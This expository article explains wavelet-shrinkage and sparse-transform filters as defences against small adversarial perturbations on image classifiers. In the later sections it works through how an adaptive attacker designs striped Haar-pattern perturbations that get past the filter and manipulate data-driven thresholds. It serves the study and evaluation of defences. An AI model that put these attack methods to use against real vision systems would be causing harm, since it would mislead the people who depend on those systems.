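# Sparse transforms as a defence against small bounded image perturbations, and how informed attackers get past them

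## Small bounded perturbations and the idea of filtering them out

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns a label such as "tiger cat" or "bus". An adversarial perturbation is a change to those values, chosen to make the label wrong and small enough that a person still sees the same picture. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of VGG-19, a network that may correctly recognise a tiger cat but report a bus after slight changes to the pixels.

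One family of defences borrows from signal processing. Engineers have long cleaned noisy images by writing each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, deleting the patterns with small weights and adding up the rest. If an adversarial perturbation is a kind of noise, doing the same before classification should remove it. The defence's success depends heavily on whether the attacker knows about the filter.

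### What the attacker may change

Without a limit on the change the problem is empty, since an attacker could simply replace the cat with a photograph of a bus. The most common limit applies to each pixel separately. Write x for the image, a list of N numbers, and e for the perturbation. The attacker may add any e that satisfies

$$\|e\|_\infty = \max_i |e_i| \le \varepsilon$$

so every pixel may change, but none by more than the budget ε. This is an l-infinity perturbation. The changed image must also remain a valid image, with no pixel darker than black or brighter than white.

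Papers usually scale brightness to run from 0 to 1, but image files store it as a whole number from 0 to 255, so perturbation budgets are often written as fractions of 255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark for robust classifiers, uses 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. It uses 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs. Budgets of 0.2 to 0.3 are normal for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses 0.3. People can still read the digits after such large changes because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can change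 each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same flat grey.

These budgets are disputed conventions. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors spot the attacked images almost every time. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) concedes that limits of this type match real threats poorly, but defends them on the grounds that a system that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. The limits seem good enough for judging a filter, because its designers claim protection within a stated ε, and an attack that stays within the same ε tests that claim.

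### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest classifier computes a score w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel and b is a constant, and picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. A perturbation moves the score by w·e, the sum of the products wᵢeᵢ. Each product is as large as the budget allows when eᵢ has full size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The worst perturbation is therefore e = ε sgn(w), and it raises the score by

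$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{N} |w_i| = \varepsilon \|w\|_1$$

which is ε times the l1 norm of w. To lower the score, the attacker reverses every sign.

Suppose a strip of four pixels, with brightness between 0 and 10, has values x = (9, 7, 3, 5). A linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 1, −3) and bias b = −1 gives it a score of 18 − 7 + 3 − 15 − 1 = −2. If each pixel can change by at most 1, the perturbation that raises the score most is (1, −1, 1, −1). It adds 2 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 7, so the score becomes 5 and the label flips.

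Real images have far more than four pixels, which makes the damage worse. If the weights have average size m, the score can change by εmN, as Goodfellow and colleagues observed, so the damage grows in proportion to the number of pixels even though ε stays fixed. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the score can move by 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and by 47 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528. Random changes of the same size have much less effect because their contributions mostly cancel. Their typical total grows only with the square root of N, and is about 0.017 for the small image and 0.12 for the large one.

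The effect is easy to produce in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier of this kind, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unperturbed digits and 99% after the worst-case perturbation with ε = 0.25.

Researchers disagree about how far this carries over to deep networks. In *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018) note that common networks consist of linear operations and switches. Once an image has set the switches, the network computes a linear function of the pixels, and a small enough perturbation flips few switches. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports contrary evidence that the network passes through many different linear pieces between an image and its adversarial version. The formula ε‖w‖₁ is exact for a linear classifier.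 For a deep network, it explains why many small changes can matter, but the size of their effect has to be measured.

### Searching for the worst perturbation

A deep network has no single weight vector w, so an attacker uses the gradient of the loss. The loss rises as the network does worse on the true label, and its gradient shows which way to nudge each pixel to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. On a two-class linear classifier, this gives the worst perturbation exactly. On a deep network, the gradient changes along the way, so one long step can miss the worst perturbation.

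Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$$

Here y is the true label, L the loss, α the step size and Π the projection, which returns the image to within the budget. For an l-infinity budget, the projection moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value. Mądry and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks with steps of 2 brightness levels inside a budget of 8, from a random starting point. When they restarted the search from very many such points, the final losses were close together, which they took as evidence that PGD is about as strong as a gradient-based attack can be.

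The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the attacker's budget. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so researchers run an attack and count the images that are still labelled correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might have caused more errors. The estimate can therefore depend heavily on the attack used. For example, one network that Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked images labelled 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty.

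Like a weak attack, gradient masking can make a defence look more robust than it is. The defence leaves the attacker with gradients that are zero or point the wrong way, so PGD fails although adversarial images still exist. Filters are prone to this because a filter that rounds numbers, as JPEG compression does, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers with zero gradients from their benchmark for this reason. Attacks that use no gradients can help check for masking. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes square patches at random positions and uses only the scores that the classifier returns.

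### Writing the image in another basis

This kind of filter first rewrites the image as a weighted sum of patterns. For images of N pixels, the patterns are N basis functions, ψ₁ to ψ_N, that form an orthonormal basis. This means that the squares of the entries of each pattern sum to one and the dot product of any two different patterns is zero. Every image can be written as such a sum, and the weight of each pattern, called its coefficient, is the dot product of the pattern with the image. The N coefficients keep all the information in the N pixel values, and their squares have the same sum, often called the energy, as the squares of the pixel values.

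The Haar wavelet gives the simplest useful example. The primer *Wavelets for Computer Graphics* (Stollnitz, DeRose and Salesin, 2015; first published in 1995) applies it to a strip of four pixels, (9, 7, 3, 5). The transform averages the pixels in pairs, giving 8 and 4, and keeps the difference between the first pixel of each pair and its average, giving 1 and −1. Repeating this with the two averages gives an overall average of 6 and a difference of 2. The result is (6, 2, 1, −1), where 6 is the overall brightness, 2 measures the contrast between the left and right halves, and 1 and −1 describe the fine detail. Scaling the wavelet patterns to unit length changes these numbers to 12, 4, 1.41 and −1.41, whose squares sum to 164, the same total as the squares of the pixel values.

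The cosine transform uses waves in place of blocks. Its first pattern is flat, and the others, in the form that Romberg and Davenport (2019) give in their lecture notes, are

$$\psi_k[n] = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}}\,\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\pi k}{N}\left(n+\tfrac12\right)\right), \qquad k = 1, \dots, N-1$$

where n counts the pixels from 0 to N − 1. For the four-pixel strip the coefficients are 12, 3.70, 2 and −1.53. Each wave runs across the whole strip, whereas the two finest Haar patterns cover only two pixels each, a difference that will matter once an attacker starts to exploit the basis.

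A signal is K-sparse in a basis if only K of its N coefficients differ from zero, and approximately sparse if the others are small. How sparse an image is depends on the basis. The two largest Haar coefficients of the strip hold 160 of its 164 units of energy, or 98%, while the two largest cosine coefficients hold 96% and the two brightest pixels only 79%. Stollnitz and colleagues show that in an orthonormal basis the squared error from deleting coefficients equals the sum of their squares, so deleting the smallest ones adds the least error. On the strip, deleting the two smallest Haar coefficients gives (8, 8, 4, 4), which is still recognisably bright on the left and dark on the right.

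### The defender's argument

A sparse transform represents most of the image with a few large coefficients. The perturbation changes every pixel by a tiny amount, and when its signs follow a classifier's weights, it looks like fine-grained noise. Deleting the small coefficients should therefore remove most of the perturbation but little of the image. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues explain this geometrically. Small changes add up to a large one only because there are so many dimensions, so a filter that confines the image to K of its N dimensions leaves the attacker with only K.

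The four-pixel strip bears this out. These are its Haar coefficients beside those of the worst perturbation from before:

| Haar pattern | Image (9, 7, 3, 5) | Perturbation (1, −1, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| ½(1, 1, 1, 1) | 12 | 0 |
| ½(1, 1, −1, −1) | 4 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2 | −1.41 | 1.41 |

The perturbation lies entirely in the two rows that the filter deletes. The filter turns both the attacked strip (10, 6, 4, 4) and the clean strip into (8, 8, 4, 4), which the classifier scores at −1 and labels correctly. The filter also removes detail from the clean strip, which moves its score closer to zero, from −2 to −1.

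The defender puts a preprocessor g in front of a classifier f, so the defended system is f(g(x)). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes many published defences in this form, with the condition that g(x) ≈ x, because a filter that changed ordinary images much would make the classifier inaccurate. Filters differ in how they choose which coefficients to delete, and the simplest sets every coefficient below a threshold to zero.

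### What the attacker knows

The attacker in the table computed the perturbation from w alone, attacking f without accounting for g. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues call this unaware attacker "semi-white box", and other papers use "oblivious". An adaptive attacker knows both f and g and searches for a perturbation that fools f(g(x)). If g has no usable gradient, the attacker can replace g with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient.

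Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying the unaware attacker as a threat model, because Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography holds that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. A wavelet filter has no key, so it should stay secure even when all of it is public. An unaware attack can still show that a filter does nothing, but surviving one is weak evidence of safety. Even a defender who tries adaptive attacks can miss the one that works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences whose papers had attempted adaptive evaluations. Athalye and colleagues say the difficulty arises because the attacker needs only one perturbation that works, while the defender has to show that there is none.

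A third attacker, between these two, can only send images to the system and read the answers. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues needs only the final label. It starts with an image that the system already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original, keeping a step only if the label is still wrong. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, found that putting one preprocessor in front of a classifier made the best query-based attacks up to seven times less effective. They also showed that an attacker can use queries to work out which preprocessor is in use, and then do better than one who ignores it. The filter may therefore not stay secret even if the attacker never sees the code.

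An adaptive attacker can easily defeat the filter on the four-pixel strip with the perturbation (1, 1, −1, −1). This perturbation stays within the same limit of 1 per pixel, but it lies wholly in the second Haar pattern, which the filter keeps. The strip becomes (10, 8, 2, 4), the filter returns (9, 9, 3, 3), and the score is 2, which again gives the wrong label. The filter helped somewhat, since it reduced the most a perturbation can move the score from 7 to 3, but a shift of 3 was still enough to change the label here.

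The four-pixel example doesn't show whether filtering works on photographs, where the filter might delete 95% of the coefficients. It leaves open whether a real image is sparse enough to lose that many and still be classified correctly. It also leaves open whether an attacker who stays within the perturbation budget can always fit enough of the perturbation into the remaining coefficients to change the classification.

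## How wavelet shrinkage treats random noise and chosen noise

It was easy to see which two coefficients to delete on the four-pixel strip, but a photograph has tens of thousands, so the filter needs a rule. The usual rule is wavelet shrinkage, which the statisticians David Donoho and Iain Johnstone developed in the early 1990s to clean up noisy measurements. It works well on random noise for reasons that can be stated exactly, but an attacker can keep one of them from holding without exceeding the pixel budget.

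### Transform, threshold, invert

Shrinkage has three steps. The filter computes the wavelet coefficients of the noisy image, changes each one separately by comparing its size with a threshold t, and turns the results back into pixels. Hard thresholding keeps a coefficient y unchanged if it is large enough and otherwise replaces it with zero:

$$\eta_{\text{hard}}(y) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } |y| > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

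Soft thresholding also moves every surviving coefficient towards zero by t:

$$\eta_{\text{soft}}(y) = \mathrm{sgn}(y)\,\max(|y| - t,\ 0)$$

On the four-pixel strip, hard thresholding with t = 1.5 again gives (8, 8, 4, 4). Soft thresholding also cuts the left-right coefficient from 4 to 2.5. If it leaves the overall average unchanged, the strip becomes (7.25, 7.25, 4.75, 4.75), which has the same shape with less contrast.

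Most researchers prefer the soft rule despite that loss of contrast. Chang, Yu and Vetterli (2000), in *Adaptive Wavelet Thresholding for Image Denoising and Compression*, point out that the hard rule jumps at the threshold, which leaves abrupt artefacts. In their tests on four grey photographs, three soft-thresholding methods all had clearly lower error than the best possible hard thresholds, even though the researchers used the clean image to choose those hard thresholds.

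In two dimensions, the Haar transform at level j divides the image into blocks of 2^j by 2^j pixels. Each block has three coefficients, which compare its left half with its right half, its top half with its bottom half, and one diagonal pair of quarters with the other. Coefficients with the same level and orientation form a subband. After the last level, one average per block remains, and the filter normally leaves these averages unchanged because they carry the broad brightness of the image.

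### Why random noise disappears

Suppose a camera adds an independent Gaussian (bell-shaped) error with standard deviation σ to each pixel. An orthonormal transform is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and this kind of noise has the same distribution in every direction. Each coefficient therefore also receives an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ.

This gives the filter something to aim at. The threshold should sit just above the largest value that noise alone is likely to produce among N coefficients. Donoho and Johnstone's universal threshold is

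$$t = \sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$$

where log is the natural logarithm. For a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, N is 50,176 and the threshold is 4.65σ. A Gaussian error exceeds that about three times in a million, so pure noise on an image of this size vanishes completely about 85% of the time and otherwise usually leaves a single stray coefficient. The 85% creeps towards 100% as N grows.

Donoho (1995) proved this in *De-Noising by Soft-Thresholding*. With probability tending to one, the filtered signal is at least as smooth as the clean one, up to a constant factor, by many definitions of smoothness, so a blank signal with added noise comes back blank. The theorem is for one-dimensional signals, but the same reasoning covers images, including those whose pixels record the average brightness of a small square, as a digital camera's do.

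Smoothness alone is cheap, since a filter that returned a blank picture every time would have it too. The second half of the theory concerns accuracy, and it compares the filter with an oracle. Write θ₁ to θ_N for the clean coefficients. The oracle may either keep a noisy coefficient as it stands or replace it with zero, and it knows which choice is better in each case. Keeping a coefficient costs σ² in expected squared error and deleting it costs θᵢ², so the oracle pays whichever is smaller. Donoho and Johnstone proved that soft thresholding at the universal threshold, which has no such knowledge, satisfies

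$$E\|\hat\theta - \theta\|^2 \le (2\log N + 1)\left(\sigma^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(\theta_i^2, \sigma^2)\right)$$

where θ̂ stands for the filtered coefficients. The reason is easiest to see one coefficient at a time.

If the clean coefficient is zero, the noise almost never exceeds the threshold, and the expected squared error is at most σ²/N. All N coefficients together can therefore add at most σ², which is the separate σ² term in the formula. If the clean coefficient is very large, the filter keeps it but shrinks it towards zero by t. The error is then the noise plus a fixed shift of t, so its expected square is σ² + t² = (2 log N + 1)σ². The oracle's expected squared error is σ², so the filter's is 2 log N + 1 times as large. A small but non-zero coefficient usually becomes zero, which gives a squared error of about θᵢ², the same as the oracle's. No case is worse than that of a large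 coefficient, so the factor 2 log N + 1 covers them all.

For the 224 by 224 image the factor is 22.6. Leaving the noise in gives an expected squared error of Nσ², so the inequality guarantees an improvement only if the image is sparse. If K coefficients are large and the rest are exactly zero, K must be below about 2,200, or 4.4% of the total. The oracle is still a sensible standard, because Donoho shows that no method can bring the worst-case expected error below the oracle's worst-case error divided by 2.22, over any class of signals that stays the same when coefficients shrink or change sign.

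The inequality as Donoho states it allows the errors in different coefficients to be correlated, provided they are jointly Gaussian and none has a variance above σ². Correlation is allowed because expected errors add up whether or not the noise terms are correlated. The argument does need the cap on each coefficient's variance, which prevents the noise from concentrating on any one pattern. It also assumes that the noise is unrelated to the clean image, so that an error is as likely to push a coefficient up as down.

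### Thresholds that fit the image

The universal threshold t rises with the number of pixels, regardless of what the picture contains, and shifting every large coefficient by t visibly changes the picture. Chang and colleagues report that this threshold over-smooths photographs. Two later methods choose a separate threshold for each subband from the data.

SureShrink, also by Donoho and Johnstone, uses a formula of the statistician Charles Stein that estimates a filter's squared error without access to the clean signal. The online tutorial *Stein Unbiased Risk Estimator* gives it for a general filter. For soft thresholding of n coefficients it becomes

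$$\mathrm{SURE}(t) = -n\sigma^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(y_i^2, t^2) + 2\sigma^2\,\#\{i : |y_i| > t\}$$

The sum measures how far the filter moves the data, and the last term adds 2σ² for every coefficient the filter keeps. For the noisy coefficients 5, −0.8, 0.3 and 1.1 with σ = 1, the estimate with no threshold is 4, the expected energy of the noise. It falls to 1.15 at t = 1.1 and rises to 2.71 at 1.67, the universal threshold for four coefficients. The best threshold is 1.1, which removes the three small values and shrinks the 5 less than the universal threshold would. SureShrink uses the threshold that minimizes the estimate in most subbands, and the universal threshold in subbands with little energy.

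BayesShrink, which Chang and colleagues proposed, begins from the observation that the coefficients in one subband of a photograph follow a sharply peaked distribution, with many values near zero and a few large ones. Its threshold is

$$t = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_X}, \qquad \sigma_X^2 = \max(\sigma_Y^2 - \sigma^2,\ 0)$$

Here σ_Y² is the mean square of the noisy coefficients in the subband and σ_X² is the estimated mean square of the clean ones. A subband with strong image content gets a low threshold, and one that holds nothing beyond the expected noise has all its coefficients set to zero. If the noise level is unknown, the filter estimates it from the median size of the coefficients in the finest diagonal subband, where photographs usually have little content. In tests on four photographs, BayesShrink's squared error was within about 5% of that from the best possible soft thresholds for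 the two smoother images. For the two detailed ones it was mostly within 6%, but up to 20% higher when there was little noise.

Both methods depend more on the statistics of the noise than the universal threshold does. Stein's formula assumes Gaussian errors, and the subtraction σ_Y² − σ² is right only if the noise and the image are uncorrelated. Some defences nevertheless use BayesShrink unchanged, including the method in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (Prakash, Moran and colleagues, 2018). Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) follow wavelet denoising with a network that enlarges the image. In *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, they state that the clean and adversarial coefficients are "mutually independent". That can't be literally true, because an attacker computes the perturbation from the image. It may be a fair approximation for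 an unaware attacker, whose perturbation could happen to be uncorrelated with the image's wavelet coefficients, but an adaptive attacker has no reason to keep the two uncorrelated.

### An opponent who changes the coefficients

Chosen noise isn't foreign to the theory of shrinkage. Before Donoho turns to Gaussian errors he solves a version of the problem with no randomness at all, in which "a clever opponent" picks the noise to do the most damage. The observed coefficients are

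$$y_i = \theta_i + \delta u_i, \qquad |u_i| \le 1$$

and the filter is soft thresholding with t = δ. Suppose δ = 1 and a clean coefficient is 5. The opponent lowers it to 4, the filter takes off another 1, and the result is 3, an error of 2δ. For a clean coefficient smaller than 2δ, the worst the opponent can do is to make the filter delete it, which costs θᵢ². The worst total squared error is therefore

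$$\sum_i \min(\theta_i^2,\ 4\delta^2)$$

No other rule can do much better than soft thresholding. An observed 4 could have come from a clean 5 the opponent lowered or a clean 3 the opponent raised, and any single answer is off by at least 1 for one of them. Donoho uses this ambiguity to prove that, over the same kind of class as before, every rule has a worst-case squared error of at least the largest value of Σ min(θᵢ², δ²). The worst-case squared error of soft thresholding is therefore within a factor of four of the best possible. Soft thresholding also never returns a coefficient larger than the clean one, so the opponent cannot use it to create new structure.

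The result for Gaussian noise can be proved the same way, because random errors almost always stay below σ√(2 log N) and so can be treated as errors chosen by an opponent with δ equal to that value.

Donoho's guarantee against a malicious opponent with a bounded budget doesn't apply directly to l-infinity attacks on images. It assumes a bound on changes to the coefficients, while an l-infinity budget limits changes to the pixels, and the transform doesn't preserve that limit.

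### What a pixel budget allows in each coefficient

A coefficient is a weighted sum of pixels, so the attacker's reach follows from the same argument as for the linear classifier, with the basis function ψ in place of the weights w. Hölder's inequality gives

$$|\psi \cdot e| \le \|\psi\|_1 \|e\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\|\psi\|_1$$

and an attacker again reaches the limit by matching signs, this time those of ψ. All basis functions in an orthonormal basis have the same energy, but their l1 norms can differ enormously.

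A two-dimensional Haar pattern at level j covers 2^j by 2^j pixels, or 4^j in all. The squares of its entries must sum to one, so each entry is 2^(−j) or −2^(−j), and the l1 norm is 4^j × 2^(−j) = 2^j. The largest change an attacker can make to a coefficient is proportional to this norm, so it doubles with each level, whereas the typical size of random noise in a coefficient is the same at every level.

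The figures below come from direct calculation, not a published experiment. They are for a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels with ε = 8/255, or 0.0314. If every pixel moves up or down by ε at random, the noise in each coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.0314, and the universal threshold for that noise level is 0.146. The table compares the largest change an attacker can make to a coefficient with this threshold.

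| Level | Block size in pixels | Coefficients in each subband | Largest change | Above the threshold of 0.146? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 2 | 12,544 | 0.063 | No |
| 2 | 4 × 4 | 3,136 | 0.125 | No |
| 3 | 8 × 8 | 784 | 0.251 | Yes |
| 4 | 16 × 16 | 196 | 0.502 | Yes |
| 5 | 32 × 32 | 49 | 1.004 | Yes |

Levels 1 and 2, the first two rows, hold 94% of all coefficients. At these levels, no perturbation within the budget can push a coefficient over the threshold if its clean value is zero. This guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the filter, and it covers the fine-grained noise that the defender's argument is about.

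The guarantee no longer holds from level 3 upwards, but the attacker cannot push all the larger coefficients to their limits at once. Moving every pixel by ε gives a total energy of Nε², and a single subband at its limit uses all of it, because the number of coefficients falls by a factor of four per level while the square of the largest change rises by the same factor. Nine of the fifteen subbands lie above the threshold, and an attacker can fill any one of them completely or divide the energy among several.

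### A perturbation that the filter keeps

In a flat mid-grey image, all the clean coefficients are zero except the block averages. Adding ε or −ε at random to each pixel spreads the noise energy over all 50,176 coefficients, at about 0.031 each. The filter removes nearly all of this noise, and in more than 99% of such images it sets every coefficient it thresholds to zero.

An attacker can instead cover the same image with copies of one level-3 Haar pattern. The 28 × 28 = 784 blocks fill the image exactly, and in each block the left four columns go up by ε and the right four go down by ε. Every pixel again moves by ε, so the total energy is the same as before. But that energy is now concentrated in 784 coefficients, 1.6% of all coefficients, and each is 0.251, which is above the threshold.

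So a perturbation that changes every pixel need not be dense in the wavelet basis, though the defender assumed it would be. That assumption holds for random changes, which are spread out in any orthonormal basis, and it may hold well enough for an attacker who doesn't know about the filter. Mustafa and colleagues describe adversarial perturbations as generally high-frequency detail. Prakash and colleagues report otherwise for ordinary attacks, which took no account of any filter.

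An attacker benefits from knowing where the filter's block boundaries lie. If the striped pattern shifts two pixels sideways, its level-3 coefficients all become zero. Its energy moves to 3,136 level-2 coefficients of 0.125 each, and the filter deletes them all. An attacker who doesn't know the boundaries could lose the whole pattern this way. A simple remedy is to make the pattern twice as wide, with blocks of 16 pixels, so that some coefficients stay above the threshold however far it shifts.

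The attacker can also choose the pattern's sign independently in each of the 784 blocks, and so can pick the combination that disrupts the classifier most. The pattern must get past the filter to fool the whole system, but whether any combination succeeds also depends on how the network responds to stripes four pixels wide.

The filter doesn't threshold the block averages, so an attacker can also brighten some of the 32 by 32 blocks by 8 levels and darken others by the same amount, and the whole change will survive at any threshold. Again, this helps the attacker only if the classifier is sensitive to such broad changes.

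### How much of the change gets through

Soft thresholding weakens the striped pattern on a flat image. Each coefficient falls from 0.251 to 0.105, and after the inverse transform the stripes are about 3.3 brightness levels high instead of 8. Hard thresholding would leave them unchanged. Soft thresholding weakens the level-5 pattern much less, because subtracting 0.146 from 1.004 leaves 85% of it.

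Photographs aren't flat, which makes the defence weaker. Suppose a clean coefficient is 1.0, perhaps because an edge runs through the block. Without an attack, the filter returns 1.0 − 0.146 = 0.854. If the attacker adds 0.251, it returns 1.251 − 0.146 = 1.105. The filter subtracts the same threshold in both cases, so the full 0.251 reaches the classifier. Even the smallest patterns pass through in full in such a block. The next table shows how much the attack changes the filter's output for several clean coefficients.

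| Clean coefficient | Attacker adds | Change after soft thresholding | Change after hard thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.251 |
| 0.140 | 0.063 | 0.057 | 0.203 |
| 1.0 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 1.0 | 0.251 | 0.251 | 0.251 |

The guarantee at levels 1 and 2 protects the empty parts of an image but not the parts with strong detail. In the third row, the clean coefficient is just under the threshold, and the attacker's small change raises it above. Hard thresholding then more than triples that change, because it keeps the clean 0.140, which it would otherwise have set to zero, along with the attacker's 0.063. Soft thresholding never enlarges a change, which is a better reason for a defender to choose it than how the image looks.

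A defender could raise the threshold at each level j to 2^jε, the most the attacker can change a coefficient there. This would restore Donoho's guarantee for coefficients that are zero in the clean image. But the filter would also erase any difference in average brightness between the two halves of a block that is smaller than 2ε, or 16 levels out of 255. Shadows, skies and soft textures contain many such differences. Large coefficients would still pass on the attacker's change in full.

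The methods that choose a threshold from the data do worse against the striped pattern than the universal threshold does. Suppose the defender sets σ = ε. On the flat image with random signs, the energy in a subband is no more than the noise should supply, so BayesShrink deletes all or nearly all of the coefficients. With the stripes, the mean square in their subband is 64 times σ², and the formula attributes nearly all of that to the image. The threshold drops to 0.004, and 98% of the perturbation gets through. If BayesShrink instead estimates the noise from the finest diagonal subband, the estimate is zero, so the threshold is also zero and the stripes pass through unchanged. SureShrink also sets the threshold to zero, because Stein's estimate for this subband is smallest at t = 0.

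An attacker can also make BayesShrink remove image content. Suppose the clean coefficients in a level-3 subband are all 0.3 or −0.3, and the attacker moves each one towards zero by the permitted 0.251, leaving a magnitude of 0.049. BayesShrink then estimates that the subband contains little image content and raises its threshold from 0.003 to 0.026. This cuts the magnitudes to 0.023, about half of what the attacker left.

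## How sparse natural images are in a fixed basis

A filter that keeps 5% of a photograph's coefficients is useful only if removing the other 95% does little harm to the picture or to the classifier's accuracy. Engineers have known for decades that most photographs look almost unchanged after such a cut. The cut affects classifiers more than human viewers, and how much accuracy they lose depends on the images and on how the network was trained.

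### Energy at each scale

Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, analysed six photographs of natural scenes in England and Greece, with no buildings or roads in them. Field measured the amplitude of the light-dark variation at each spatial frequency f, the number of cycles across the picture. The scenes looked quite different, but in all six the amplitude fell roughly as 1/f, so the energy of each wave fell as 1/f². The number of waves between f and 2f grows as f², so every octave (a doubling of frequency) holds about the same energy.

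Field attributes the 1/f spectrum of natural images to scenes having no preferred viewing distance. Stepping back from a surface moves its detail to higher frequencies, and only a 1/f spectrum keeps the energy in each octave the same when that happens. The sample was only six photographs, and the paper names exceptions, such as a field of grass and the night sky.

Wavelet levels correspond roughly to octaves. Each coarser level has the same energy in a quarter as many coefficients, so the typical coefficient is twice as large. The image therefore stands out most from camera noise at the coarse levels. But the largest change an attacker can make to a Haar coefficient also doubles with each coarser level, so it is the same fraction of the typical image coefficient at every level.

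A 1/f spectrum alone doesn't make an image sparse. If a 224 by 224 image had equal energy in every octave, keeping only the lowest 5% of frequencies would lose about 30% of the energy, excluding the average brightness. Photographs are sparser than this because most of the energy within each octave is near edges.

Field described each photograph with small wave patterns, each confined to one region and one range of frequencies, and ranked the patterns by response. The strongest few carried the largest share of the energy when each pattern covered between half an octave and one and a half octaves, as wavelets roughly do. The best basis is different for some artificial images. Dots scattered over 1% of the pixels can be described with those pixels alone but require almost every Fourier wave, while a sum of ten waves requires only ten of 65,536 Fourier coefficients but most of the pixels.

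### How fast the error falls

Sort the coefficients by size and suppose that the k-th largest is Ck^(−γ), where C sets the overall scale and γ the speed of decay. Keeping the M largest leaves a squared error of

$$\sum_{k>M} C^2 k^{-2\gamma} \approx \frac{C^2}{2\gamma-1}\,M^{1-2\gamma}$$

provided γ is greater than ½ and M is well below the total number of coefficients. Mallat and Falzon (1998), in *Analysis of Low Bit Rate Image Transform Coding*, found that γ is about 1 for most natural images, both in wavelet bases and in cosine bases applied block by block. Their results concern compression to less than one bit per pixel, where success depends mostly on approximating the image with few coefficients. With γ = 1 the error is about C²/M, so keeping twice as many coefficients halves it.

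Candès and Wakin (2008), in *An Introduction To Compressive Sampling*, rebuilt a photograph of about a million pixels from its 25,000 largest wavelet coefficients, discarding the other 97.5%. They describe the difference as hardly noticeable. The choice of basis matters more when fewer coefficients are kept. For one photograph used in lectures, keeping the largest 1% of wavelet coefficients gives a relative error of 0.031, compared with 0.057 for the largest 1% of cosine coefficients. Keeping the 1% of cosine coefficients with the lowest frequencies, a choice that doesn't depend on the picture, gives 0.075.

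### Edges are cheap and texture is expensive

A theoretical argument suggests that γ = 1 in wavelets. Candès and Donoho, in *Curvelets*, considered an idealised picture that is smooth except for a jump in brightness along a smooth curve, such as the outline of a plain object. Away from the curve, the fine wavelet coefficients are negligible. Halving the block size doubles the number of blocks that the curve crosses and halves the size of each coefficient there, so the k-th largest coefficient is proportional to 1/k.

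Fourier waves give a less sparse representation than wavelets because each wave crosses the whole image, so an edge anywhere affects all the coefficients. Curvelets represent edges more sparsely than wavelets because they are long, thin patterns in many orientations, and one can lie along a stretch of edge that would take many square wavelets. When a curvelet's width halves, its length shrinks only by a factor of √2, so the number needed to follow a curve grows more slowly than with wavelets.

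| Patterns | Squared error after keeping M | Extra coefficients needed to cut the error a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier waves | M^(−1/2) | 10,000 times as many |
| Wavelets | M^(−1) | 100 times as many |
| Curvelets | M^(−2)(log M)³ | 10 times as many, ignoring the logarithm |

Candès and Donoho also report that no reasonable scheme can beat M^(−2) for such pictures, even one that adapts its patterns to each image. Curvelets come close with fixed patterns, although there are more curvelets than pixels, so they don't form an orthonormal basis. All these rates describe what happens as M grows large, so they are a weak guide for a 32 by 32 image, which has only 1,024 coefficients per colour channel.

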